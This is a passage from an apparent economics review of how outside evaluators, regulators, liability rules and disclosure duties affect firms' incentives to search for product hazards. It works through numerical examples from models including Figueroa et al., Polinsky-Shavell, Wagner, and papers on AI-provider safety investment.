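An overseer who competes with an employee can also motivate him, up to a point. In *Employee Initiative and Managerial Control* (Rantakari 2010), a manager and an employee each produce an idea, and the manager chooses between them. An employee with no competition pursues pet projects because he knows the manager has nothing better to approve. If the manager produces a few ideas of her own, he has to offer something more useful to the firm. If she produces too many good ones, he sees little chance that she will choose his and stops trying. The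 firm does worst when the manager is involved enough to discourage the employee but not good enough to replace him.

### Having someone to convince

An employee who has to persuade a decision maker may work harder than one who can make the decision himself. In Che and Kartik (2009), *Opinions as Incentives*, an adviser and a decision maker both want a decision as close as possible to the truth, but they start with different beliefs about what the truth is. The adviser can put in effort for a chance to obtain evidence. He can hide evidence but cannot fake it.

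Suppose a decision maker and an adviser are estimating how safe a toy is on a numerical scale. The decision maker's best guess is 0 and the adviser's is 1, and each thinks the truth varies around their own guess with a variance of 1. A test result also has an error variance of 1, so anyone who sees it moves halfway from their guess towards the result. The loss is the square of the decision maker's error. Without a test, the adviser expects a loss of 2, of which 1 comes from uncertainty and 1 from what he sees as the decision maker's mistaken belief. If both see a test result, the loss from uncertainty falls to 0.5 and the loss from disagreement to 0.25, so the test is worth 1.25 to the adviser. If he had already agreed with the decision maker, he would gain only 0.5, because there would be no disagreement for the test to reduce.

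If the adviser can hide the result, he has another reason to test. The decision maker treats silence as a sign that he found something unwelcome and moves her decision away from his opinion, so he wants evidence to show her. The drawback is that he hides some results. Che and Kartik find that a decision maker choosing among advisers should still pick one who disagrees with her at least slightly.

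Che and Kartik qualify Aghion and Tirole's claim that the power to decide makes an agent search more. If the adviser with a guess of 1 makes the decision himself, the test is worth 0.5 to him instead of 1.25, because he can act on his own opinion without it. This effect, which Che and Kartik call complacency, does not arise in Aghion and Tirole's main model, where an uninformed agent and an uninformed principal would both do nothing.

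How much a developer gains from a public test depends heavily on whether the disagreement is about facts or about interests. An adviser who shares the decision maker's beliefs but wants her to rate the toy 1 point higher than it deserves gains only 0.5 from a public test, because he doesn't expect it to change her mind in his favour. If he also believes the toy is safer than she thinks, with a guess of 1, the gain is 2.25. If he suspects it is less safe, with a guess of −1, the gain is 0.25. An evaluator's scepticism should therefore most motivate developers that honestly expect to pass. Those developers may choose tests they expect to pass, which aren't necessarily the ones most likely to reveal a hazard.

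### Taking away the safe option

People who haven't investigated tend to choose a compromise. *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay, 2005) shows that forbidding the compromise can make them investigate, even when everyone would agree on what to do if they knew the facts.

His example has three possible situations, with probabilities of 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, and a best action for each. The principal and agent each lose nothing if the agent takes the right action, 4 if the action is one step away from it, and 16 if it is two steps away. An uninformed agent picks the middle action and loses 3 on average. Knowing the situation would avoid that loss, so the agent investigates only if the effort is less than 3. If the principal forbids the middle action, an uninformed agent has to pick one of the extremes and loses 7 on average. An informed agent loses 1 on average, because the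 middle action is still right a quarter of the time. Investigating is now worth 6 to the agent.

The ban makes the two parties better off in total if investigating costs between 3 and 4. Below 3, the agent would investigate even without the ban, and above 4, the extra knowledge is worth less than the cost of investigating plus the loss of the middle action. The principal must also be able to keep the ban in place, because both parties would sometimes prefer the middle action once the agent has finished investigating.

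For a toy maker, the compromise might be to sell an untested toy with a vague warning on the box. If the evaluator refused vague warnings, the firm would have to show that the toy is safe or take it off the market. Some toys should carry a warning, and the rule would lead to the wrong decision on those. The rule could also fail if the firm itself is allowed to choose between selling the toy without a warning and withdrawing it. Szalay's agent shares in the loss from a bad guess, but a firm that pays for little of the harm could respond to the ban by removing the warning and still selling the toy.

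### Opposed advocates

The last argument, made by Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) in *Advocates*, is that two partisans will often find more than one neutral investigator. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, explain why. A decision maker often cannot write a contract that pays for information, but can pay according to the decision that follows. An investigator who finds one argument for a change and one against it leaves the decision unchanged, as if he had found nothing. So once he has one good argument, looking for an opposing one can only lose him his reward.

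Suppose searching for evidence on either side of a decision costs $12,000 and succeeds 40% of the time. If two advocates each search one side, each wins when he finds evidence and his opponent does not, which happens 24% of the time. A $50,000 prize then just covers the cost of his search on average. Now suppose a single investigator would get the same $50,000 for moving the decision in either direction, and has already found evidence on one side. Searching the other side would cost him another $12,000 and carry a 40% chance of finding evidence that loses him the prize.

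Beniers and colleagues add that an advocate may give up if his opponent finds evidence early, because he can then do no better than a draw. Keeping both searching requires paying them for draws too, which is expensive. Having one search first and then setting the other's reward is cheaper, but it slows the decision or leaves each side less time to search.

Outside evaluation has some of this structure if the developer argues for release and the evaluator argues against it. Together they may well find more than a neutral investigator would. But the developer's job is then to find evidence of safety, while the evaluator looks for hazards. The total search could rise while the developer's own search for hazards falls, unless the firm also rewards some of its staff for arguing against release.

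The result also depends on the decision maker's ability to promise rewards. In *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017), the experts receive no such rewards and care about what the decision maker believes. Each expert then searches less when the others search more, even if they want opposite things. An expert who doesn't look for favourable evidence can expect the others' reports to move the decision maker some of the way towards the belief it would support, so he has less reason to look. The decision maker may be better off with one biased expert than with several.

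Whether extra experts help also depends on whether disclosure or concealment is costly. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models experts who already have their information and choose whether to reveal it. If disclosure is costly, each expert reveals less when there are others, and adding experts can leave the decision maker worse off even when the experts have opposing interests. If concealment is costly, each expert reveals more when there are others. An outside evaluator is therefore more likely to draw out what a developer already knows if concealment is costly for the developer than if disclosure is.

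## Models in which firm and regulator both investigate

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss and the subordinate investigate at the same time. Regulators often begin after a product is on sale, and a firm that expects this can choose how much to find out beforehand. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models such a firm and its regulator. The regulator is a public evaluator that can also fine the firm or ban the product.

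The firm has a fixed budget of money and staff, so investigating harm leaves less for getting the product to work and lowers the firm's chance of having anything to sell. Figueroa and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which promised 20% of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, failed to deliver them, and disbanded the team.

### A budget split between building and checking

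Suppose the firm puts a share p of its budget into investigating. It then learns the size of the harm with probability p, and any result is public. It spends the rest on development, which succeeds with probability F(1 − p), where F increases with development spending.

A product that works goes on sale. If the firm has revealed the harm, the regulator either bans the product or allows it and charges a fine that depends on the harm. Otherwise the regulator can investigate, learning the harm with probability r at a cost that rises at an increasing rate with r. It can also try to ban the product without proof, although courts or politicians may block the ban. It cannot fine a firm for a harm that nobody has shown. The regulator cares about customers and the fines it collects, but not about the firm's profit.

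Let K be the firm's expected profit from a working product if everyone knows the harm, and U its expected profit if nobody does at the time of launch. The firm chooses p to maximise

F(1 − p)[pK + (1 − p)U].

Moving the first 1% of the budget from development to investigation gains the firm about 0.01(K − U). It also costs about 0.01f(1)U, where f(1) is the rate at which the chance of success falls. So the firm investigates only if

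K − U > f(1)U.

In the simplest case, the chance of success equals the share of the budget spent on development, and f(1) is 1. The firm then investigates only if K is more than twice U, and the best share of its budget to spend on investigating is p = 1/2 − U/(2(K − U)). If K is $500,000, the firm spends 17% of its budget on investigating when U is $200,000 and nothing when U is $250,000 or more.

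In the toy maker's model, finding a hazard is useful because the firm can redesign the toy. Figueroa and colleagues have in mind products that are hard to change, such as asbestos, lead paint and social media platforms. The firm then values evidence only for its effect on what the regulator does, and most of their results follow from this.

### Who ought to investigate

A planner who controlled both the firm and the regulator and counted everyone's gains would assign most of the investigation to whichever could do it more cheaply. Figueroa and colleagues suggest that regulators should lead in aerospace, where diverting engineers is expensive and methods for assessing harm are well established. They suggest that firms should lead on digital platforms, where regulators struggle to assess harm. They do not estimate the costs in either industry.

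The best division of work also depends on how valuable the product is. When its total benefit to the firm and its customers is far below the expected harm, society loses little if the product never appears. The firm should therefore investigate heavily, even at the risk of failing to develop it, and the regulator can mostly rely on a ban. As the benefit rises towards the expected harm, the firm should do less and the regulator more. Figueroa and colleagues call the two investigations substitutes in this range and complements once the benefit exceeds the expected harm. In that higher range, both parties should do less as the benefit grows, because evidence becomes less likely to justify a ban.

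The words have a different meaning here than in the toy maker's model. They describe how two ideal amounts change with the value of the product, and we can't infer from this how a firm would respond to a more active regulator.

### An efficient regulator and an idle firm

Suppose the toy maker is developing a toy that would earn it $1 million and benefit customers by another $1 million. The toy is equally likely to do $400,000 or $5.6 million of harm. The average harm is $3 million, so without evidence the toy should come off the market. If the harm is the smaller amount, which is true half the time, society gains $1.6 million by keeping the toy, so knowing the harm for certain is worth $800,000 on average.

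Suppose it costs the regulator $1 million × r² to have a probability r of learning the harm. The regulator should spend $160,000, for a 40% chance, and the firm should put 37.5% of its budget into investigating. But the regulator ignores the firm's profit, so without a fine it counts a gain of only $600,000 from keeping the less harmful toy and investigates only enough for a 15% chance. To make it investigate enough, the law would have to let it collect a fine equal to the firm's entire $1 million profit. The firm would then earn nothing by showing that the toy does little harm, so it would have no reason to find out.

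Figueroa and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their model, every combination of fines, budgets and banning powers that makes the regulator act efficiently gives the firm no reason to investigate. When the expected harm is below the total benefit, this holds even without an extreme fine, because an efficient regulator leaves the product on sale while nobody knows the harm. Evidence can then only bring the firm a fine or a ban.

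The second half of the result is more convincing. In the toy example, the firm earns nothing whatever it does, so readers may wonder why it would develop the toy at all. The question does not arise in the model because, by assumption, the firm's budget has no other use.

When the expected harm is below the total benefit, a regulator with enough money would also investigate too much, because it gains from fines and ignores the profit the firm loses under a ban. An efficient regime therefore limits the regulator's budget as well as its powers.

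### Banning without proof

If the fine takes only part of the profit, the regulator's power to ban a product without proof can give the firm a strong reason to investigate. The firm is like the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model when his uninformed boss approves nothing until he shows her evidence.

Suppose the ban always succeeds. A toy maker that launches without evidence can then stay on the market only if the regulator discovers that the harm is small, so U equals rK. Substituting this into the firm's rule gives p = 1/2 − r/(2(1 − r)). The better the regulator is at finding out, the less the firm investigates, and at r = 0.5 the firm stops. The regulator's search is therefore a strategic substitute for the firm's in this model. The fine affects the firm's choice only indirectly, by making the regulator more eager to investigate.

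The table applies this to the new toy. It assumes that the firm still develops the toy when the fine takes all its profit.

| Rule | Regulator's chance of learning the harm | Firm's budget share for investigating | Average gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal choices by both | 40% | 37.5% | $250,000 |
| Ban without proof, $1 million fine | 40% | 0% | $160,000 |
| Ban without proof, $200,000 fine | 20% | 37.5% | $234,000 |
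| Ban without proof, no fine | 15% | 41% | $228,000 |
| Ban without proof, regulator never investigates | 0% | 50% | $200,000 |

With a $200,000 fine, the firm investigates the right amount, but the regulator investigates only half as much as it should. If the regulator never investigates, the firm investigates too much, spending half its budget on evidence and halving its chance of producing a working toy. A regulator that investigated as much as it should could learn some of the same things later without reducing that chance.

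A ban without proof can also remove good products. Figueroa and colleagues consider the US ban on cyclamate sweeteners excessively cautious, but say the US ban on thalidomide prevented severe harm.

The power to ban a product gives the firm an incentive to investigate only if the regulator would use it. When customers' benefit is larger than the expected harm, the regulator prefers to leave an uninvestigated product on sale, and no combination of the three tools makes the firm investigate. When the expected harm is somewhat greater, the tools can work, but using them may not be worthwhile. In a set of numerical examples, the total benefit is 2, and customers receive half of it. If the expected harm is 1.49, the firm should ideally spend 40% of its budget on investigating, but the best feasible regime does not try to make it investigate and relies on the regulator instead. If the expected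 harm is 2.01, the best regime uses the ban. The firm then spends 42% of its budget on investigating, compared with an ideal of 48%, and the regulator has a 57% chance of learning the harm, compared with an ideal of 76%.

The model supports a ban without proof mainly for products that look very dangerous. It assumes the firm cannot hide what it finds. Figueroa and colleagues expect a regulator to be more cautious with secretive firms, which could make those firms investigate either more or less.

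### Racing a competitor

Now suppose two firms are developing competing products and the winner takes the whole market, partly by luck. A firm now loses more by investigating, because doing so reduces both its chance of having a working product and its chance of beating its rival. The firm can also use whatever its rival reveals. Each firm therefore investigates less than a monopolist would.

Two competing firms may still discover more than one would. In Figueroa and colleagues' example, a monopolist spends 47.5% of its budget on investigating, which gives it a 47.5% chance of revealing the harm. When luck plays little part in who wins the market, neither of two competing firms investigates at all. When luck matters more, each spends 18% of its budget, and the chance that at least one reveals the harm is 33%. When luck matters more still, each spends 31%, and the chance rises to 52%. A firm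 that would probably lose the market by falling slightly behind can spend little on investigating harm, so the regulator has to do most of the investigating.

### When the outside testers are rivals

Competitors sometimes do the testing. In 2002 the Dutch authorities stopped sales of Sony's PlayStation because a cable contained cadmium, reputedly after a tip from a competitor, and Sony missed out on $110 million in revenue. In *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, Plambeck and Taylor (2015) model an industry in which each firm decides how hard to try to meet a safety or environmental standard and how much to test its rivals' products. A firm that finds a violation tells the regulator, which blocks the product, and the remaining firms can sell at higher prices.

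Rivals can be better than a regulator at testing products for restricted substances, because they often already own the equipment and know which suppliers are unreliable. Plambeck and Taylor cite an estimate that checking one personal computer for six restricted substances could cost the authorities as much as $200,000.

Suppose rivals would catch half of all violations, and a regulator then starts testing enough to catch a fifth by itself. In the model, the rivals cut back until they and the regulator together catch only half. A rival's gain from another test depends on how likely the violation is to come to light anyway, so the regulator's testing displaces an equal amount of detection by rivals. The toy maker responded to an outside laboratory in the same way when every round of testing cost the same. Violators are as likely to be caught as before, so firms try no harder to comply.

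If the regulator tests heavily, rivals stop testing. Further testing by the regulator then catches more violations but can also make firms comply less. Plambeck and Taylor construct a case in which the regulator increases its testing of one firm. The firm's rivals expect to compete with it less often, so they expect more profit from the market and work harder to meet the standard. More of them then reach the market, which reduces the heavily tested firm's expected profit, so that firm puts less effort into complying.

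In another case, one of two firms is the better tester, and ending the regulator's tests makes both comply more. The better tester becomes less likely to lose its own product, so it has more to gain from removing its rival's product and tests that product hard. The rival complies more to avoid losing its product, and the better tester complies more because it could have the market to itself. These cases prove that heavy testing can backfire, but they don't show how often it would.

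In this model, the regulator's testing displaces testing by competitors, not by the product's maker. The model treats a maker's inspections of its own products as compliance effort, which a small amount of testing by the regulator leaves unchanged. Plambeck and Taylor say that testing by third parties would have the same effects as testing by a regulator. Their model therefore gives more reason to worry that an official evaluator will discourage other outsiders from looking for hazards than that it will weaken the developer's own search.

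When enforcement relies on rivals, they do not test a weak brand because removing it from the market would hardly raise prices, so its maker does not bother to comply. The number of firms also matters. The 2015 draft favours a moderate number of competitors, while the abstract of the published version, *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, recommends the approach for large or concentrated markets.

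### Safety duties on downstream firms

A general-purpose AI model often reaches its users through a second firm, which adapts it for a purpose such as medical screening. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show how the model's provider could do less safety work if a regulator requires that firm to make the finished product safe.

In the simplest example, the provider first raises safety from zero to some level, at a cost equal to the square of that level. The downstream firm then raises it further, at a cost equal to the square of the increase. Revenue equals the final safety level. If the firms split revenue evenly and face no regulation, each contributes 0.25, so final safety is 0.50. The provider's profit is its 0.25 share of revenue minus its cost of 0.0625, or 0.1875.

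Now suppose the law requires the downstream firm to reach 0.49. If the provider contributes nothing, the downstream firm will still reach 0.49 on its own, because its revenue of 0.245 just exceeds its cost of 0.2401. The provider can then earn 0.245 without spending anything, so it contributes nothing, and final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

That is a small drop, but a lower requirement can reduce safety more. With the same even split and a requirement of 0.38, a provider that contributes nothing earns a profit of 0.19, slightly more than the 0.1875 it could earn by contributing, so final safety falls to 0.38. A requirement of 0.60 raises safety, but the provider contributes only about 0.05, just enough to keep the downstream firm in business.

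These figures depend on the fixed split. When Laufer and colleagues let the firms choose the split that maximises their joint profit, the provider's contribution at a requirement of 0.49 drops only from 0.25 to 0.245, though safety still falls. They also find that requirements on both firms can help everyone. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the downstream firm 1, final safety doubles from 0.50 to 1 and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25, because each can rely on the other to meet its requirement.

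Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a different conclusion about the provider. In this model, several competing downstream firms lose money when accidents happen. They reduce the risk by buying more data for safety training, at a constant price per unit. Suppose each firm wants the equivalent of 100 units. If the provider's own training is worth 40 units to a firm, the firm buys 60. If that training is worth 70 units, the firm buys 30. The firms' investment falls as the provider's rises, but total investment never falls.

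In Tsoy's model, a safety duty on the downstream firms never reduces the provider's investment and may increase it. If the provider trains the model to 100 units of safety and the law demands 120, each firm must pay for the other 20, unless the provider does the extra training once for all of them and charges for it. Laufer and colleagues reach a different result, which Tsoy attributes to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters a good deal too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms agree on shares of revenue before the provider invests, so a provider that invests less keeps the same share. In Tsoy's, they negotiate fees after the provider invests, so a provider with a less safe model gets a lower fee.

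Both papers are about investment in safety, which includes training and repair as well as search. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly. The papers are therefore most useful for showing that a duty on one firm can change what another firm does, and that the direction of the change depends on the contract between them.

### Testing to convince buyers

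Firms may also test because their customers want evidence. *Regulating New Product Testing* (Collard-Wexler, Grennan and Steck, 2024) models this for makers of coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open the arteries of the heart. It bases the model's numbers on market data from 2004 to 2013, when the European Union required much less testing than the United States. The doctors who choose stents are experts and dislike uncertainty, so a well-tested stent sells better than an equally promising one with less evidence.

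With no testing requirement, a stent at the 90th percentile of expected quality gets 7.8 tests in the model, while the median stent gets only 0.3. Better products have more buyers, so their makers gain more from reducing uncertainty. Makers test even the best stents too little because they receive only part of the benefit. A planner would give the median stent 13.6 tests and the one at the 90th percentile 18.8.

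In the model, a simple testing requirement can work well if it allows for what firms would do anyway. Without a requirement, the market achieves 63% of the best possible benefit to society. Requiring at least 12 tests for every product raises this to 93%. Some firms then stay out of the market, but those that enter test more. A regulator that assumed firms would never test voluntarily, and ignored the firms that stay out, would require 15 tests and achieve only 72%.

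Requiring a certain level of proven quality works less well, achieving 78%. A promising stent might need four tests to reach the standard while a less promising one needs ten, even though society gains more from testing the promising one. Similarly, a developer that expects to pass an evaluation easily might stop looking for hazards once it has enough evidence to pass.

The regulator in this model certifies the firms' results but does no testing of its own, so the firms cannot rely on anyone else's search. The result also depends on buyers who understand the evidence and care about the risk. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models the opposite case, in which an AI algorithm harms society at large. The developer can release the algorithm to a small group first to learn about the harm, but it has less reason to do so than a planner would because it bears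 only its own share of the harm.

In related work, Rogers (2025, *Regulating the Innovators*) found that severe adverse events did not increase after the US Food and Drug Administration deregulated some established types of medical device. Voluntary testing could help to explain this, but so could legal liability.

### What determines the direction

In the table, a plus means the rule or the outsider's work leads the firm to do more, a minus means it leads the firm to do less, and a zero means no change.

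| Model | Who investigates, and when | Who decides | Effect on the firm | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figueroa and colleagues, efficient regulator | Firm before sale, regulator after | Regulator | No investigation | Evidence cannot raise the firm's profit |
| Figueroa and colleagues, ban without proof and a partial fine | Firm before sale, regulator after | Regulator | + from the power to ban, − from better investigation by the regulator | An uninvestigated product looks dangerous enough to ban |
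| Figueroa and colleagues, two competing firms | Both firms before sale, regulator after | Regulator | − for each firm, + or − for the two together | Money spent on investigating can lose the market |
| Plambeck and Taylor, light testing by the regulator | Rivals and regulator before sale | Regulator | − for rivals' testing, 0 for the maker's compliance | A rival gains only from violations that others would miss |
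| Plambeck and Taylor, heavy testing by the regulator | Regulator before sale | Regulator | Rivals stop testing, and the maker's compliance can fall | The value of complying depends on which rivals remain |
| Laufer and colleagues, weak duty on the downstream firm | Nobody; both firms invest in safety before sale | Regulator sets the minimum | − for the provider | The firms agree on revenue shares before investing |
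| Tsoy, duty on downstream firms | Nobody; all firms invest in safety before sale | Regulator sets the minimum | 0 or + for the provider | The provider negotiates its fee after investing |
| Collard-Wexler and colleagues, minimum number of tests | Firm before sale | Regulator sets the minimum, then buyers choose | + for firms that enter, while others stay out | The required tests exceed what buyers' demand for evidence would produce |

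## Why a firm may prefer not to know

A firm that finds a hazard may have to tell buyers about it, and an injured customer's lawyer may later use the test report in court. In the toy maker's model, both possibilities add to G, the loss from knowing, and if G is high enough, the firm doesn't search at all. Such a firm is wilfully ignorant, meaning that it avoids knowledge because having it would bring a loss. It doesn't need to lie or conceal anything because it never produces a test report.

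### Permission to stay silent

A numerical example shows why firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model learn less when they must disclose what they learn. Suppose a firm can make a toy at no cost and has a million potential buyers. The most each would pay for a harmless toy ranges evenly from $0 to $1. The toy is equally likely to be harmless or to cause an average of $0.40 of harm per buyer, and the firm does not have to compensate anyone. Buyers subtract the harm they expect, h dollars, from what they would pay for a harmless toy. The firm's best price is therefore (1 − h)/2 dollars, and its profit is (1 − h)²/4 million dollars.

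If the firm must disclose what it learns, testing leads to a profit of $250,000 when the toy is harmless and $90,000 when it is harmful, or $170,000 on average. If the firm does not test, buyers expect the average harm of $0.20 and the firm earns $160,000, so the test is worth $10,000 to the firm.

Now suppose firms may keep their test results private, and half of all firms, each with its own toy, can afford to test. Firms with good results announce them. Firms with bad results, a quarter of the total, stay silent, as do the half that never tested. Buyers can't tell these two groups apart, so they expect about $0.27 of harm from any silent firm, which then earns about $134,000. A firm that tests has an even chance of earning $250,000 instead of $134,000, so the test is worth about $58,000. That is $48,000 more than when firms must disclose their results. About $22,000 of the increase comes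 from being able to hide bad results. The other $26,000 comes from the lower earnings of untested firms, which buyers now suspect of hiding something.

Firms with bad news can hide it by staying silent only because some silent firms really are ignorant. The ignorant firms would like to prove that they don't know, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor could not confirm this. A government has a better chance because it can issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath.

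More testing can leave society worse off. Suppose half the firms can test, at a cost of $30,000 each. If disclosure is compulsory, none of these firms tests, and the average toy brings its maker and buyers a combined benefit of $240,000. If disclosure is voluntary, they all test, and the average benefit falls to $230,000 after the cost of testing. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better for society, depending on the costs of testing and on what buyers want.

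Firms in this model can change only their prices. If the toy maker could remove the harm for free and prove it had done so, it would have no bad news to hide after a test, and the test would be worth $90,000 under either rule. Compulsory disclosure should therefore discourage search most when hazards are expensive to fix.

If a government could dictate how thoroughly firms investigate, it could require disclosure without causing firms to learn less. The testing rules Polinsky and Shavell describe are much narrower. US bicycle makers had to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers had to test for resistance to flames but not for poisonous smoke.

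The result changes under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm its product does, however careful it was. Buyers who expect full compensation don't care about the risk, so it makes no difference whether the firm has to disclose it. In the example, the firm bears the harm as a cost, its profit is again (1 − h)²/4, and the test is worth $10,000 under both disclosure rules. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, all firms take the required care and pay nothing, so permission to stay silent still encourages testing.

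### Does failing to test count as carelessness?

Courts applying a negligence rule have to decide whether a careful firm would have tested. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) compares several answers. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) extends that analysis to cautious firms that can buy insurance.

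Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that children can easily open a toy's battery compartment. If they can, injuries will cost $400,000 on average. A stronger catch costs $100,000 and would cut the cost of injuries to $150,000. Without a test, the catch isn't worth fitting, because it would prevent only $50,000 of injuries on average. The expected cost of injuries is then $80,000. With a test, the firm can fit the catch only when it is needed, and the average cost of catches and injuries together is $50,000. The test is therefore worth $30,000 to society.

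| Rule | Firm's average cost without a test | Firm's average cost with a test | Value of the test to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $80,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Negligence, where failing to test counts as carelessness | $80,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Negligence, judged by what the firm knew | $0 | $20,000 | −$20,000 |

Under strict liability, the firm values the test exactly as society does. If failing to test counts as carelessness, the firm values the test too highly. This is because a firm that tests and fits the catch where needed no longer pays for the remaining injuries. It would buy a $40,000 test even if the test were worth less than that to society. A court could prevent this by treating a firm as careless only if it skipped a test worth at least its price.

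If the court considers only what the firm knew, the firm will refuse even a free test. A firm that does not test has no good reason to fit the catch, so it is not at fault and pays nothing, while a firm that tests must buy the catch one time in five. But if the chance of a dangerous compartment were one in two, the catch would be worth fitting without a test, and an untested firm would have to fit it every time. A test would then save the firm $50,000 on average. Judging a firm by what it knew therefore encourages ignorance mainly when an ignorant firm is required to do very little.

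Insurance can make ignorance attractive even under strict liability. A firm that doesn't test its toy can insure it for a fixed $80,000. A firm that tests pays nothing four times in five, but otherwise pays $250,000 for the catch and the insurance. Testing saves $30,000 on average, but a cautious firm may prefer the certain cost. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a better insurance policy solves this problem. In the example, the insurer could charge $50,000 to every firm that tests, and pay for the catch whenever the test shows it is needed. The insurer would have to know which firms had tested.

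### Penalties with a ceiling

Some firms could never pay for all the harm their products might do. Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, model a firm that starts with a private opinion of a product's risk, gradually gathers evidence, and then launches or abandons the product. A regulator can penalise the firm only if the product does damage, and the largest possible penalty is smaller than the damage.

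With no penalty, the firm launches immediately. With the largest penalty, it still launches on weaker evidence than society would want if the penalty is smaller relative to the firm's profit than the damage is relative to the product's benefit to society.

Suppose a product would earn the firm $1 million and bring society $2 million in benefits, but would do $20 million of damage if it turned out to be dangerous. The largest penalty the firm could face is $4 million, and based on the evidence so far, there is a 10% chance that the product is dangerous. Another round of tests would cost $200,000 and catch half of dangerous products, with no false alarms. The firm expects to earn $600,000 if it launches now and $550,000 if it tests first, so it launches. The expected net benefit to society is zero if the firm launches now and $700,000 if it tests first.

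The regulator can't raise the penalty, but it can lower it for firms that investigate. If firms that run the extra tests face a penalty of only $2 million, testing first is worth $650,000 and the firm does it. Halving the penalty for everyone would not work, because the firm would then expect $800,000 from launching immediately. Poggi and Strulovici prove that penalties that fall as the firm's evidence gets stronger can lead to more investigation than any flat penalty. After an accident, the regulator needs to know how strong the evidence was at launch, but it doesn't need to ask for the firm's private opinion of the risk. If the firm could hide unfavourable results, it might get the lower penalty without deserving it.

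### Wagner's case against tort law

In the models above, an injured customer can always show what caused the injury, but this is often impossible when a poison acts slowly. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, the legal scholar Wagner (1997) argues that American tort law, which covers lawsuits for injuries and other wrongs, therefore rewarded firms for not testing. Her argument has four premises.

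1. To win, an injured person must show that the product more likely than not caused the injury.
2. If the injury is a cancer that appears decades after exposure, showing this takes scientific research.
3. The manufacturer is best placed to do the research, and nobody else is likely to do it.
4. A manufacturer that does the research may give its opponents the evidence they need, and even an exemplary testing programme does not reliably protect it from lawsuits.

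A manufacturer that wants to limit its liability therefore does better not to test. Suppose the costs are the same as in the battery example, but the injuries are illnesses that appear decades later. If the firm hasn't tested, one victim in ten can prove the cause. If it has tested and found the danger, every victim can. Under strict liability, the untested firm expects to pay $8,000 and the tested firm $50,000, including the cost of making the toy safer. Testing now leaves the firm $42,000 worse off, whereas it was worth $30,000 in the battery example, where every victim could prove the cause.

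Wagner makes a similar objection to Shavell's 1992 article, which concludes that strict liability leads firms to learn the right amount. In her view, that conclusion depends on a mistaken assumption that victims have other sources of evidence.

Her argument does not cover harms that are easy to trace, such as a child choking on a small part, or the rare and distinctive diseases that doctors can link to some substances. She is concerned with tests that firms could reasonably run but don't, and she does not blame manufacturers for questions that science cannot answer. For example, showing with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million would take six million rodents, half of them unexposed for comparison.

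Wagner reports that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of chemicals in commerce. She cites a comparison by the US National Research Council, which found enough information to assess health hazards at least partially for 94% of pesticides and 92% of drugs, but only about 10% of largely unregulated chemicals. The contrast suggests that firms test much more when regulators require it. It doesn't show how much of the gap is due to fear of lawsuits, because a firm might skip an optional test to save money. Wagner notes that nobody appeared to have measured how liability affects testing for slow-acting harms.

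Disclosure rules can give a manufacturer another reason not to look for hazards. It has to report only the results it has, and reporting a worrying one may lead to demands for more tests or proceedings to restrict its product. Wagner (2004) extends the argument to environmental law and adds that, when the stakes are high, firms also pay to discredit public research that makes their activities look harmful.

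Several proposals would increase firms' legal liability for remaining ignorant of hazards. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* suggests that courts treat a failure to test as a public nuisance, so that people could sue without first proving an injury. Wagner's *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022) builds on the "knowledge remedy" proposed by the legal scholar Alexandra Lahav, which would use tort law to produce the missing research.

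Schachtman Law's *The Knowledge Remedy Proposal* replies that Lahav ignores the extensive testing already required of drugs before and after approval. It also points out that a single study of disease in a population rarely proves that a product is harmful, and that ruling out a suspected link takes many studies. The point about drugs is fair and consistent with the figures Wagner cites, but it doesn't rebut her argument about chemicals that nobody has to test. The point about single studies matters more for her argument, because it means that one bad result is less dangerous to a manufacturer than her fourth premise suggests. The manufacturer's lawyers may still advise against running the study.

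Courts also sometimes hold firms responsible for what they should have known. Poggi and Strulovici begin with a California case that cost paint makers hundreds of millions of dollars in 2019 for damage from lead paint sold before the 1978 ban. The court essentially reasoned that the companies knew or should have known of the danger. But that cost came more than 40 years after the ban, and a firm that discounts distant losses may not worry much about it.

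### Secret tests and leaked results

Some harms come to light only after the first customers have suffered them. Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, finds that sellers who must compensate these customers may test too much or too little. A seller may test too much in secret, hoping to fix or withdraw a harmful product before the public detects the harm. It may also test too little because a whistle-blower could leak a bad result. Larger damages could correct both problems, but courts would have to tailor them to each case. Lee finds that granting sellers immunity for unknowable harm is a simpler solution.

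Legal scholars disagree about whether firms should be liable for unknown risks. Henderson (2016) approves of American rules that spare innovative firms potentially ruinous liability for latent, unknowable risks. Page, writing when asbestos lawsuits were attracting wide attention, favoured strict liability for certain risks unknown at the time of sale, to give firms a modest incentive to make products safer.

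In practice, it is hard to decide which hazards were unknowable. Wagner quotes the scholar Mary Lyndon, who observed that a harm that was not especially hard to discover may still come as a surprise because of the innovator's own choices. A court that wrongly treats such a harm as unknowable will reward the firm for not looking for it.

### If the evaluator will find it anyway

An outside evaluator can make ignorance less useful. The argument runs as follows.

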